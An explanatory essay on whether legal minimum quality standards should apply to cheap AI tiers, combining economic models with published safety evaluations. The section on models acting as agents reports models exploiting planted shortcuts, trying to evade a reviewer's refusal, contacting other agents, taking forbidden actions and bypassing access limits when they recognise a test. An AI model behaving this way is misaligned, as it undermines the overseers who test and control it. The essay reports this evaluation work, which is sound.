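# Minimum quality standards for cheap AI services and their effect on safety

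## What is a minimum quality standard, and which AI services are cheap?

A minimum quality standard, which economists often call a floor, is a legal rule that bars the sale of any product or service below a set level of quality or safety. Governments have long set floors for cars, food, medicines and the work of doctors and electricians, mostly because buyers struggle to judge these things and because mistakes injure people. Some people now want the same for artificial intelligence, where anyone can use a chatbot for free and a company can buy a million words of machine-written text for less than a dollar. They worry that the cheapest services are also the least safe, and that sellers have little reason to fix this. Opponents worry that a floor would leave some people with no service at all.

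### Ways to write a floor

Suppose a plain portable electric heater sells for $20, and one that switches off when it tips over sells for $30. A government that wants fewer fires could regulate inputs, for example by requiring every factory to employ a qualified inspector. It could regulate tested results, for example by banning the sale of any design that stays on when a laboratory knocks it over. It could require makers to hold a licence to sell heaters, which they lose if they break its conditions. Or it could ban a whole type, such as heaters with an exposed element.

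Real rules mix these types, since a licence usually comes with input rules or tests, but each type fails in a different way. Officials can easily check whether a factory follows an input rule, such as employing an inspector, but the factory can comply and still make bad heaters. A test measures something closer to what people care about, but makers then design their products to pass it. Licences tend to favour the firms that already hold them. A ban removes good versions of a product along with the bad ones.

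For AI, an input rule might require safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers. A results rule might require a model to refuse a given share of dangerous requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around that training. The rule would also need to limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing nearly everything, which would make it of little use. A licence might limit the sale of medical chatbots to approved firms, and a ban might keep chatbots out of toys for children under five.

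Unlike a minimum standard, a label, a tax and liability for harm all allow the $20 heater without a cut-off switch to be sold. A label must state that the switch is missing, but a buyer can read it and still choose to save $10. An $8 tax raises the plain heater's price to $28, and many buyers will then pay $2 more for the switch, though nobody has to. Liability makes the manufacturer pay for a fire after it happens. If one plain heater in 10,000 starts a fire that does $50,000 of damage, the manufacturer should expect to pay $5 per heater. The switch costs $10, so the manufacturer leaves it out and charges $25.

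Under a minimum standard, nobody can buy a heater for less than $30, and with these numbers the rule costs buyers more than the fire damage it prevents. If the average fire did $200,000 of damage, the maker would expect to pay $20 in damages per heater and would fit the switch without being required to. So the case for a minimum standard is strongest where the damage is large and makers escape liability, perhaps because victims can't prove which heater started the fire, or because the maker has gone bankrupt by the time they sue.

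### The cheap end of the AI market

Most people encounter cheap AI through the free version of a big company's chatbot. Companies offer the same service in several versions, called tiers, at different prices, sometimes including a free one. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, has many tiers. The Go tier, which is above the free one, cost $8 a month in July 2026, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). The Pro plans are the most expensive and have cost up to $500 a month since OpenAI added a new one on 29 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

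A higher tier buys more usage, more features and, most importantly, a different model (the trained program that writes the answers). *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026), an article on the technology site Engadget, covered OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 generation in the app in October 2026. Every tier was included, but they did not all get the same model. In its release notes, OpenAI assigned GPT-6 Sol to Plus and higher plans, and GPT-6 Luna to Free and Go. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna as the free model in late October, so the change may have reached users slowly. Either way, free users get a Luna model, the cheapest in its family.

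OpenAI charges outside developers very different prices for these models. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and the rate is higher for text the model writes than for text they send. The Luna and Sol prices below are from OpenAI's list of 27 September 2026, and the other two are from its *Flagship models* list as it stood on 21 November. The fourth column gives the cost of a thousand short exchanges, each with 500 tokens sent and 500 written.

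| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 1,000 short exchanges | Who gets it in ordinary ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.30 | Free and Go |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $6 | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $30 | Dearer plans, as the "Pro" option |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20 | $100 | $60 | Nobody; OpenAI sells it to approved customers |

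The November list shows only Luna's half-price rate for less urgent jobs, which is consistent with an unchanged standard price. A newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 and $40, a little less than the GPT-6 Astra in the table. The most expensive model on general sale therefore costs a hundred times as much as Luna.

Among the most expensive services in the table, price is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber because skill at finding security holes is as useful to attackers as to defenders. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the previous generation, OpenAI wrote that it reserves its most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. In effect, the company runs a private licensing scheme that isn't backed by law.

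Cheap AI services are also changing quickly. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that GPT-6 Luna went on sale on 22 September at half its predecessor's price or less, with better benchmark results. OpenAI attributed the price cut to the lower cost of running the trained model and to better caching, which reuses work on text the model has already processed.

Someone who sends twenty short messages a day sends about 600 a month. At list prices, those cost 18 cents with GPT-6 Luna and $18 with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but these figures help explain why it can afford to be generous with the small model. On 6 August 2026, it made GPT-5.6 Luna the free default and promised unlimited text chats, according to its announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). It kept limits on image generation and file uploads. Engadget's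 *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that free users get a single "Think" button for harder questions, while subscribers get a slider.

The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticized the August change because free users had lost all access to the company's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was a step up from the previous free default, GPT-5.5 Instant. The article accepted this but still objected. Only OpenAI's reply concerns a minimum standard, which sets an absolute level of quality and does not limit the gap between tiers. A free tier could therefore be far worse than the $500 plan and still pass easily.

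Other cheap services come from downstream firms, which build products on a model that another company, the provider, trains and serves. At Luna's prices, a downstream firm can run a homework helper or a customer-service bot for very little. Franzen expected businesses to move routine summarising and data extraction to the cheaper model.

Discount hosts also sell cheap access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They run the models on their own machines and charge by the token. Since several hosts can offer the same model, they compete largely on price. Each host decides whether to add a safety classifier, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. Price pressure could also lead a host to cheat by model substitution, which means answering with a cheaper model than the one it promised. Some providers instead downgrade users openly.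 For example, ChatGPT's $200 plan switches to an older model once a subscriber has used up the week's allowance of GPT-6 Pro, and OpenAI explains this on its help page.

Companion apps offer a character that users talk to as a friend or romantic partner. The seller is selling that relationship, so it gains when users have long sessions and return often. A toy with a chatbot inside picks up the child's speech through a microphone and sends it to a server, where a model writes the reply. The parent pays once, but the maker pays for every conversation, so it may be tempted to use a very cheap model unless it also sells a subscription. Few parents will know which model their child is talking to.

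### Costs, hidden quality and harm to outsiders

A fixed cost is one that a firm pays once, whatever its sales. A marginal cost is the cost of serving one more request or customer. Safety training is a fixed cost. A provider that spends $1 million on it and serves ten billion answers spends a hundredth of a cent per answer. A small rival that spends the same amount and serves ten million answers spends ten cents per answer, more than 300 times the price of a short Luna exchange.

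Safety classifiers add a cost to every request. If a check cost two hundredths of a cent, it would add two-thirds to the price of a short exchange with Luna, but less than one per cent to the price of the same exchange with GPT-6 Astra. In the July system card, OpenAI listed Sol and Terra, the mid-priced model, as served with a new kind of classifier that monitors a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer midway. It did not list Luna. Cost is one possible reason, though this is a guess, and Luna may have had less need for the extra protection.

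Information asymmetry means that the seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer does not. The GPT-6 name is a small example. It covers two models whose prices differ twentyfold, and OpenAI tells subscribers on its help page to look for "GPT-6" in the menu because the label doesn't include the word "Sol". OpenAI publishes which plan gets which model, but users have to find that information and then know what the difference means for, say, a question about chest pain.

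An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the buyer or seller. For example, a cheap heater might start a fire that burns down the flat of a neighbour who had no say in buying it.

Unlike a heater, a chatbot can change after it is released, which matters for any test-based rule. The free version of ChatGPT went from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna in August and, according to the release notes, to GPT-6 Luna in October. A regulator who tested it in July would have approved a product that had been replaced by the autumn.

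### What "unsafe" can mean

People who say that cheap AI is unsafe may mean any of three problems, and a rule that addresses one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

For some people, safety means protecting users from harm such as bad health advice, encouragement of self-harm, or emotional dependence on a machine. The potential for harm has grown as free tiers have taken on more tasks. Since 2 October, free users in the United States have been able to connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT and ask about their spending and investments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the August models, describes simulating long conversations with difficult users and measuring the share of replies that followed the company's policies on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI used long conversations because some problems appear only after many exchanges. Dependence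 is an unusual defect because the user may be delighted with the product throughout.

Some unsafe answers can harm other people, such as those that help with fraud, hacking or weapons. OpenAI tests for this by staging jailbreaks over several turns and scoring whether the answers would help someone do damage. It classed all three GPT-5.6 models, including the small Luna, as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry under its own framework for tracking risks of severe harm. The company said that stricter safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than before, but also got in the way of some legitimate users, who could then retry on a less capable model.

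The third complaint is unreliability, where the answer is wrong. OpenAI measures this by having another model with web access look for factual errors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* reports OpenAI's figures, in which answers to financial, medical and legal questions were about 62 per cent less likely to contain at least one error with Luna than with the model it replaced. Unreliability can also harm the user, as when a model gives the wrong drug dose. But improving reliability can increase harm to others, because a model that makes fewer mistakes in chemistry also gives more help to a poisoner who gets past its refusals.

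### The dispute

Supporters of a minimum standard argue that buyers can't see how safe a product is, so sellers gain little by spending money on safety. They expect the neglect to be worst where profit margins are thinnest, in products used by poorer people and by children with cheap toys. They add that a buyer's willingness to take a risk doesn't settle whether it is acceptable when someone else bears it, such as a scam victim or a neighbour.

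Opponents answer that a floor makes some products illegal and doesn't by itself improve any. People who could afford only the banned products must pay more or go without. Opponents therefore expect a fall in what economists call participation, the share of possible customers who use a product at all. Users of a free service could lose out even without a price increase, because a company facing higher costs per message might bring back the cap on free chats or close the free tier in some countries. Opponents also expect small sellers to go under, for the reason suggested by the arithmetic on safety training, which would leave the large providers with less competition.

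Much of the disagreement is about what people would do without the cheap product. Someone far from a doctor may be better off with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong than with nothing, but may be worse off if a reassuring wrong answer delays a clinic visit they would otherwise have made. Some people who lose a free tier would move to an open-weight model on a discount host with no classifier, so the rule would push them towards the kind of service it was meant to remove.

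## Are the cheapest AI services less safe?

Both sides of that dispute tend to assume that cheap AI is more dangerous than expensive AI. The cleanest way to check is to compare models from one company, because models from different sellers vary in more than price. According to *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI trained both models with methods similar to those it used for Astra. So if Luna, at a hundredth of Astra's price, behaves worse than Astra, the developer's carelessness is unlikely to be the reason.

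### Resistance to jailbreaks

The most detailed figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gained an appendix on Sol and Luna on 22 September. For the main test, OpenAI had other AI models write prompts to trick earlier GPT models into giving harmful help with biology, violence or hacking. It then counted how often each new model refused the same prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacker model not used in training, so a model couldn't score well just by having seen the same style of attack before. OpenAI switched off the real product's classifiers and other safeguards, so the scores reflect only what each model learned in training.

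| Kind of request | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe risk | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

In biology, the cheaper models were less safe. About 26 in every 100 high-risk attempts succeeded against Luna, 14 against Sol and fewer than three against Astra. An attacker can also try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, five in a row would all fail 87 per cent of the time against Astra and 22 per cent against Luna. Real attempts are not independent, so these two figures only illustrate how a moderate gap grows with repeated attempts.

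Cyber is an exception to the pattern. Luna beat Sol by nearly eight points, and the two scores' margins of error don't overlap, so the gap probably isn't due to chance. On severe violence the two are practically tied. OpenAI suggested that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones. If so, Luna's cyber score is partly a result of refusing harmless questions about network security.

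OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which an attacker reads each answer and changes its approach. A model passes only if it gives no harmful help on any attempt. All three GPT-6 models did better than earlier models, and OpenAI ranked Astra and Sol as the most robust.

The difference between generations is larger than the difference between tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the paid model in the summer, refused only 5.8 per cent of the high-risk biology prompts. That figure exaggerates its weakness, because the attackers wrote their prompts to beat earlier models. Still, on this test the cheap autumn model is much harder to trick than the paid model that came before it. If a regulator had set a minimum standard in July at the paid tier's level, the free tier would probably have met it by October.

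### What a jailbreak gets the attacker

A model that is easy to jailbreak does less damage if it lacks the skill to carry out harmful requests. OpenAI measured skill as well as refusal, and Luna's lack of skill makes it safer in hacking. In one test, models had to write working attacks on recently disclosed software flaws. Astra succeeded on up to 31.5 per cent of the challenges, Sol on 5.5 per cent and Luna on none. Multiplying these rates by the share of cyber jailbreaks that got through gives a crude index of danger of about 2.7 per cent for Astra, 1.1 for Sol and zero for Luna. The two tests use different requests, so the index is weak evidence, but the most expensive model scores worst on it even though it refuses most often.

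The biology results are different. Luna scored 49.1 per cent and Sol 50.6 on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, both above the 31 per cent that OpenAI treats as a warning level. The questions give credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. The same multiplication, using the high-risk biology prompts, gives about 13 per cent for Luna and 7 for Sol. This somewhat overstates Luna's risk relative to Sol's, because Luna trailed by seven to ten points on the three other biology tests. Even so, Luna is nearly free, scores almost as well as the more expensive Sol on virology and refuses less often, which is the worst combination in OpenAI's figures.

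The safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the jailbreak tests would stop some of these attacks, but they differ between models. OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools, and said this takes significant computing power. Sol and Luna kept the previous generation's protections, which OpenAI had adapted to each model's capabilities. OpenAI had listed one of these, a classifier that monitors a model's internal activity, for Sol but not for Luna. If that is still the case, Luna is both easier to trick in biology and protected by one fewer safeguard.

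SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also let through slightly fewer harmless requests, 95.3 per cent compared with 99 per cent. A regulator would learn more from this kind of test than from the bare-model scores, because it measures something closer to what people use. The test would be most informative for Luna.

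### Ordinary and distressed users

Most people on a free tier never attempt a jailbreak. They ask about a diet, an argument or a bad week, and the free and paid tiers are much closer in safety on these questions. In its August safety report, OpenAI compared how often the free GPT-5.6 Luna and the paid GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within company policy in conversations modelled on difficult real ones. OpenAI again left out the outer safeguards, and it ran both models at their lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for the vast majority of use.

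| Subject of the conversation | Luna (free) | Sol (paid) |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 90.6% |
| Hate | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| Gore | 86.5% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 97.4% | 91.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6% | 92.2% |

Sol leads on four subjects, each by less than two points, and Luna leads on the other four, including gore, where it leads by ten points. OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores don't measure how often either model gives bad replies in daily use.

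The tests with long simulated conversations gave the same result. Luna stayed within policy in 91.1 per cent of replies about self-harm and Sol in 90.1 per cent, compared with 96.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they both replaced. OpenAI called Sol's drop statistically significant, but said it had seen no increase in bad replies when it tested the new models with real users. Neither finding suggests that a subscription gave users extra protection.

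For teenagers, the two models' scores were also within about a point of each other in August. The gap between the tiers changed little in October, but the scores dropped. OpenAI published the figures in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its safety report for the new models' release in ChatGPT, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported them in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026). The sharpest fall was on a test of whether the model lets under-18s become emotionally dependent on it, where GPT-5.6 Luna had scored 92.7 per cent and GPT-6 Luna scored 73.4. Failures on these hard cases rose from about 7 in a hundred to 27.

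The paid model, Sol, got worse too. Its score fell significantly on emotional reliance, and both models' scores fell on sexual content and age-restricted goods and activities. Only Luna's score fell on gore. In the adult test of self-harm conversations, Luna's score fell from 93.2 to 90.1 per cent and Sol's from 93.4 to 89.6.

According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI said that the new models are more willing to answer informational questions on sensitive subjects, and that human reviewers found most of the rule-breaking replies to be of low severity. OpenAI also runs an extra classifier for minors. Greater willingness to answer plausibly explains rule-breaking replies to factual questions about self-harm. It is a less convincing explanation for replies that encourage emotional reliance, because encouraging a lonely fifteen-year-old to depend on the model isn't giving information. The classifier can only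 help teenagers whom the company has recognised as minors.

These scores apparently changed because of OpenAI's decision about how readily the whole family of models should answer, which applied to free and paying users alike. Such decisions also come quickly. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its safety reports, lists a further update for Luna dated 29 October, so the cheapest model went through three published assessments in under six weeks.

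### Wrong answers

Free users are more clearly at a disadvantage on accuracy. HealthBench scores a model's answers to health questions from 0 to 100, and its Professional version uses questions from clinicians' work. In August, OpenAI reported Professional scores of 44.1 for the free tier's Luna and 54.0 for the paid tier's Sol. The gap was much smaller on the general version, which is closer to what a patient might ask, with 53.3 for Luna and 55.0 for Sol.

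Factual errors followed a similar pattern. Sol's error rate was roughly 60 per cent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three of OpenAI's sets of prompts. Luna did as well on the difficult medical, legal and financial questions, but its error rate was only about 30 per cent lower on the other two sets, one of which represents ordinary fact-heavy conversations. For every 100 errors the old model made on those two sets, Sol would make about 40 and Luna about 70. Free users were therefore nearly as well protected as subscribers on hard questions, such as those about medication, but considerably worse off on everyday ones.

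Some of this gap may come from how much computing OpenAI uses for each answer. In September, OpenAI tested the GPT-6 versions it was selling to developers. Luna and Sol both scored 60.8 on HealthBench Professional, and Astra scored 64.7. On the two broader versions of HealthBench, Luna beat Sol by about a point. These models were newer than the ones tested in August, so the comparison is loose. But the August tests used the lowest reasoning setting, which may lower a small model's score more than a large one's. A seller can improve a cheap model's answers by letting it reason for longer, but this adds to the cost of every request.

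The version of GPT-6 Luna that reached free users in October scored 48.2 on the Professional test, up from 44.1 in August, according to 华尔街见闻. Its average answer also grew from 2,920 characters to 5,289. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 because longer answers earn more points. Without the deduction, Luna would have scored 57.8. The test doesn't measure whether a worried person reads to the end of an answer that long.

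### Models that act on their own

When a model works as an agent, running commands and using tools without a person approving each step, the cheaper model often behaves better. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises with a planted shortcut that they were supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the shortcut in 59.6 per cent of cases, compared with 19.7 per cent for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. None of the GPT-6 models tried. In another test, an automatic reviewer refused to let the model run a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 7.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 4.3 per cent. The order was reversed in the GPT-6 generation, where Luna made some attempts, all unsuccessful, and Sol and Astra made none.

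A third experiment let agents come across a message board apparently used by other agents. GPT-6 Sol tried to communicate with them in 26 per cent of the runs in which it found the board, and took a forbidden action in 11 per cent. Luna did neither, but it found the board in only 76 per cent of runs, against at least 96 per cent for the other models, so some of its good conduct may be due to a lack of curiosity or skill. In the October figures in 华尔街见闻, Sol also worked around a restriction on its access more often than Luna did, in 28 per cent of cases against 15.9 per cent. OpenAI warned that the models often recognised the situation as a test and used that as a reason to ignore the restriction, so the rates are hard to apply to real work.

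OpenAI also tests the cheap model less. It left Luna out of its measurements of how well a model can control its own visible reasoning, which matter because people monitor that reasoning for signs of misconduct. It skipped the most demanding biology tests for Luna because the model had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones. Skipping them was a sensible way to save effort, but it means outsiders know less about the model that far more people use.

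### Small and large models elsewhere

At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, the larger models are safer in some respects and the smaller ones in others. In October 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Haiku 4.5, then its small model, at a third of the price of the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the company's automated tests for misbehaviour such as deception, Haiku misbehaved significantly less often overall than both Sonnet 4.5 and the much more expensive Opus 4.1. Anthropic also released Haiku under lighter security rules than the other two, because it judged the model less capable of helping someone make a weapon. The comparison is over a year old, and Anthropic has since replaced these models.

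*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt, Kernion and colleagues, 2022) tested whether larger models are harder to misuse. People wrote nearly 39,000 attacks on Anthropic models of three sizes, the largest about twenty times the size of the smallest. Among the models trained with human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, the larger ones were harder to attack. Among models without that training, size made no clear difference.

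Mazeika, Phan, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a smaller role for size. Their *HarmBench* tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, including several families whose members differed only in size. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same family. Robustness varied widely between families, and the researchers concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

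*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these apparently contradictory results. It found that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. When a developer trains models against attacks, a larger model learns to resist from fewer examples, although each example requires more computing. By this explanation, size helps only developers who do the training, and developers in the HarmBench comparison had done it to very different degrees. OpenAI's biology scores fit this explanation well, since the company says it put all three GPT-6 models through similar training and the largest gained the most from it.

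### Compressed and copied models

Sellers can also make a model cheaper by quantising or pruning it. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, for example four instead of sixteen, so that the model runs on less hardware. Pruning deletes some parameters. A discount host can do either to an open-weight model without involving the company that trained it.

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied five compression methods to three leading open models and examined eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and resistance to attack. Four-bit quantisation largely preserved the original model's behaviour and sometimes improved it. Pruning did considerable harm, even when the pruned model still performed well on ordinary benchmarks, and reducing the parameters to three bits also made models markedly less trustworthy. Moderate compression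 therefore seems to save money with little loss of safety. But customers can't see how heavily a host has compressed a model, and an ordinary quality test may not show it.

Distillation is a different technique, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. The small model can become more capable but less cautious. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had taught to reason by training them on answers from its R1 model. The distilled versions behaved less safely than the safety-trained models they had started from. Teaching the models to reason had unintentionally eroded their safety training, and preserving it would have taken more work that doesn't attract customers.

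### Price, size or developer

*Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, is the best-known government comparison of cheap and expensive models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model tested complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

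The agency belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, so independent replication would be useful. The models tested are also old now. But the difference is too large to attribute easily to the choice of tests, and price doesn't explain it. In the same evaluation, one of the American models cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, so a buyer choosing only by cost per task could have ended up with the safer product.

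The developer accounts for the largest differences in jailbreak resistance. Model size matters next most, but only where the developer has done the safety training, and then mostly for biology and some kinds of violence. Price by itself matters least. It affects safety through the resources the seller uses for each request, such as reasoning time and extra classifiers, and the clearest effect so far is that free users get more wrong answers. For distressed or dependent users, their tier has hardly mattered.

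This is a problem for a rule that targets models because they are cheap or small. It would cover Luna, which would do well on many tests, but exclude a more expensive model from a careless developer. A rule that set a required score for each kind of harm and limited over-refusal would avoid this.

All these comparisons are between models, not the cheap apps and toys that run on them. A developer can build a companion app on a well-behaved model and still instruct the model to keep a lonely user talking, which the model's test scores would not show.

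## Why might a seller spend too little on the safety of a cheap product?

The maker of such a companion app knows what it has told the model to do, but its users don't. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars, explains how this gap can drive good products off the market. Suppose a careful app costs $6 a month to run and is worth $8 to a user, while a careless one costs $2 and is worth $3. If half the apps are careful and users can't tell which, they will pay no more than the average value, $5.50. The careful sellers lose at least 50 cents a month on each customer and quit. Once users realise that only careless apps are left, they will pay at most $3. They can no longer buy a careful app, even though it is worth more to them than it costs to run.

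With these numbers, careful sellers survive only if they run more than 60 per cent of the apps. The argument fits AI products better when buyers know little about their safety. OpenAI publishes safety scores for its models, and people catch some wrong answers themselves. A parent buying a talking toy has much less information, as does a customer of a discount host that may have compressed the model.

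### Pleasing the customer who might leave

Even if buyers had better information, a seller could still spend too little on safety. Michael Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) considers a firm that charges all its customers the same price. When the firm decides whether to improve the product, it looks at the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy, because it would lose that sale if it raised the price by more than the improvement is worth to that person.

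Suppose a companion app has 1,000 subscribers and could hire staff to check on users in crisis for $1 per subscriber per month. A hundred vulnerable subscribers value this at $15.50 a month each and the other 900 at 50 cents, so the service would be worth $2,000 a month in total and cost $1,000. If the subscribers closest to cancelling are among the 900, the firm can raise its price by only 50 cents without losing them. The increase would recover $500 of the $1,000, so the firm wouldn't hire the staff.

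If the wavering customers are instead nervous parents who value supervision more than most users do, the firm will spend more on safety than the average customer wants. For companion apps, spending too little seems more likely, because the people who depend on the app most are probably the least likely to cancel.

### Making the bottom tier worse on purpose

A company with several tiers has another motive. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) studies a monopolist whose customers differ in how much they care about quality. The monopolist knows this but can't tell which customer is which, so it offers everyone the same menu of versions and prices.

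Suppose there are equal numbers of frugal and keen customers. A point of quality is worth $4 to a frugal customer and $6 to a keen one. A version with quality *q* costs *q*²/2 dollars to make, so each extra point costs more than the last. Competition would push prices down to cost, so a frugal customer would buy four points for $8 and a keen one would buy six points for $18.

A monopolist would like to charge each customer the full value of their version, $16 for the cheap one and $36 for the better one. But the keen customer would then buy the cheap version, which is worth $24 to them and costs $16. The monopolist can prevent this by cutting the price of the better version to $28 or by making the cheap version less attractive. The table shows its profit per pair of customers when the better version has six points.

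| Quality of cheap version | Price of cheap version | Highest workable price of better version | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $16 | $28 | $18.00 |
| 3 | $12 | $30 | $19.50 |
| 2 | $8 | $32 | $20.00 |
| 1 | $4 | $34 | $19.50 |
| Not sold | – | $36 | $18.00 |

The monopolist's most profitable cheap version has two points of quality. Compared with offering four points, it earns $2 less from the frugal customer and $4 more from the keen one. The frugal customer pays $8 for two points, while under competition $8 would buy four. Some degradation is always profitable in this model, because the first small cut costs the monopolist almost nothing. Going from 4 points to 3.9 loses half a cent on the frugal customer and lets the monopolist charge 20 cents more for the better version.

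How far the seller lowers the cheap version's quality depends on the mix of customers. With four frugal customers for every keen one, the most profitable cheap version has 3.5 points, and with two keen customers for every frugal one, the monopolist stops selling it. Free users of chatbots greatly outnumber subscribers, which suggests mild degradation, but a free tier brings in no revenue of its own. In the example, each point added to a paid cheap version lowers the price the seller can charge for the better one by $2. If the cheap version is free, each point lowers that price by $6. The seller needs some other reason to make a free tier good, such as the hope that its users will later subscribe.

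Degradation also works only on qualities that keen customers would miss, such as accuracy, speed and generous usage limits. Resistance to jailbreaks isn't one of them, because subscribers wouldn't cancel on learning that the free model is harder to trick. So the theory predicts that free tiers will give worse answers and perhaps refuse more harmless requests, but it doesn't explain why a seller would weaken protections against misuse.

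### Harm that the seller doesn't pay for

Externalities, or harms to people outside the sale, give a seller a reason to spend too little on safety. Suppose one request in 100,000 to a discount host helps a scammer take $500 from someone, an expected harm of half a cent per request. A classifier that stopped these scams for six thousandths of a cent per request, a fifth of the price of a short Luna exchange, would prevent losses of more than 80 times its cost. But the host's customers would get a slightly more expensive service that sometimes refuses them, and some would move to a host without the classifier.

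Liability is supposed to stop sellers from spending too little on safety, but it works badly on small sellers. A toy maker with $50,000 in assets might have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $2 million of harm. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, and a $5,000 precaution would remove it. A large company that expected to pay in full would buy the precaution. The toy maker can lose only its $50,000, so its expected loss is $500 a year and it saves money by taking the risk. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof.

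### What protects a cheap product

The main force on the other side is repeat business. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a firm will keep its promises if it earns enough on each sale to make losing its customers painful. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, restate the argument as a formula. Let *H* be the cost of supplying high quality, *L* the cost of supplying low quality and *r* the interest rate over the time that customers take to discover a cheat. An honest firm earns *P* − *H* every period, which is worth (*P* − *H*)/*r* today. A cheat earns *P* − *L* once, worth (*P* − *L*)/(1 + *r*), and then loses everyone. Honesty pays if the price is at least

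*P* = *H* + *r*(*H* − *L*).

If safe service costs $5, careless service costs $2 and *r* is 10 per cent, the price must be at least $5.30. If customers take so long to notice that *r* is 50 per cent, it must be at least $6.50. If they never notice, no price is high enough. This is a serious problem for AI, since a user will notice a made-up train time within a day but may never learn that the service also helped a fraudster.

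In this model rivals can't undercut the honest firm, because buyers would infer from a lower price that the rival meant to cheat. Rasmusen and Perri point out that buyers can draw this inference only if they know what quality costs to produce. Hardly anyone knows what it costs for AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80 per cent in July, when cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on American companies. A customer couldn't have told from the new price whether OpenAI had become more efficient, accepted a thinner margin or skimped on quality.

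Carl Shapiro's 1983 model adds the cost of building a reputation. According to the summary in Panzar and Savage's *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price* (2011), a new firm has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until customers recognise the quality, and the higher price it can charge later repays the early loss. No firm cheats in either Shapiro's model or Klein and Leffler's. To explain why real firms do, Panzar and Savage let production costs jump at random. When a reputable firm's costs rise far enough, it earns more by supplying low quality at the high price for one period and giving up its reputation. A discount host whose computing costs suddenly rose would face the same temptation, and could easily lower quality through heavier compression.

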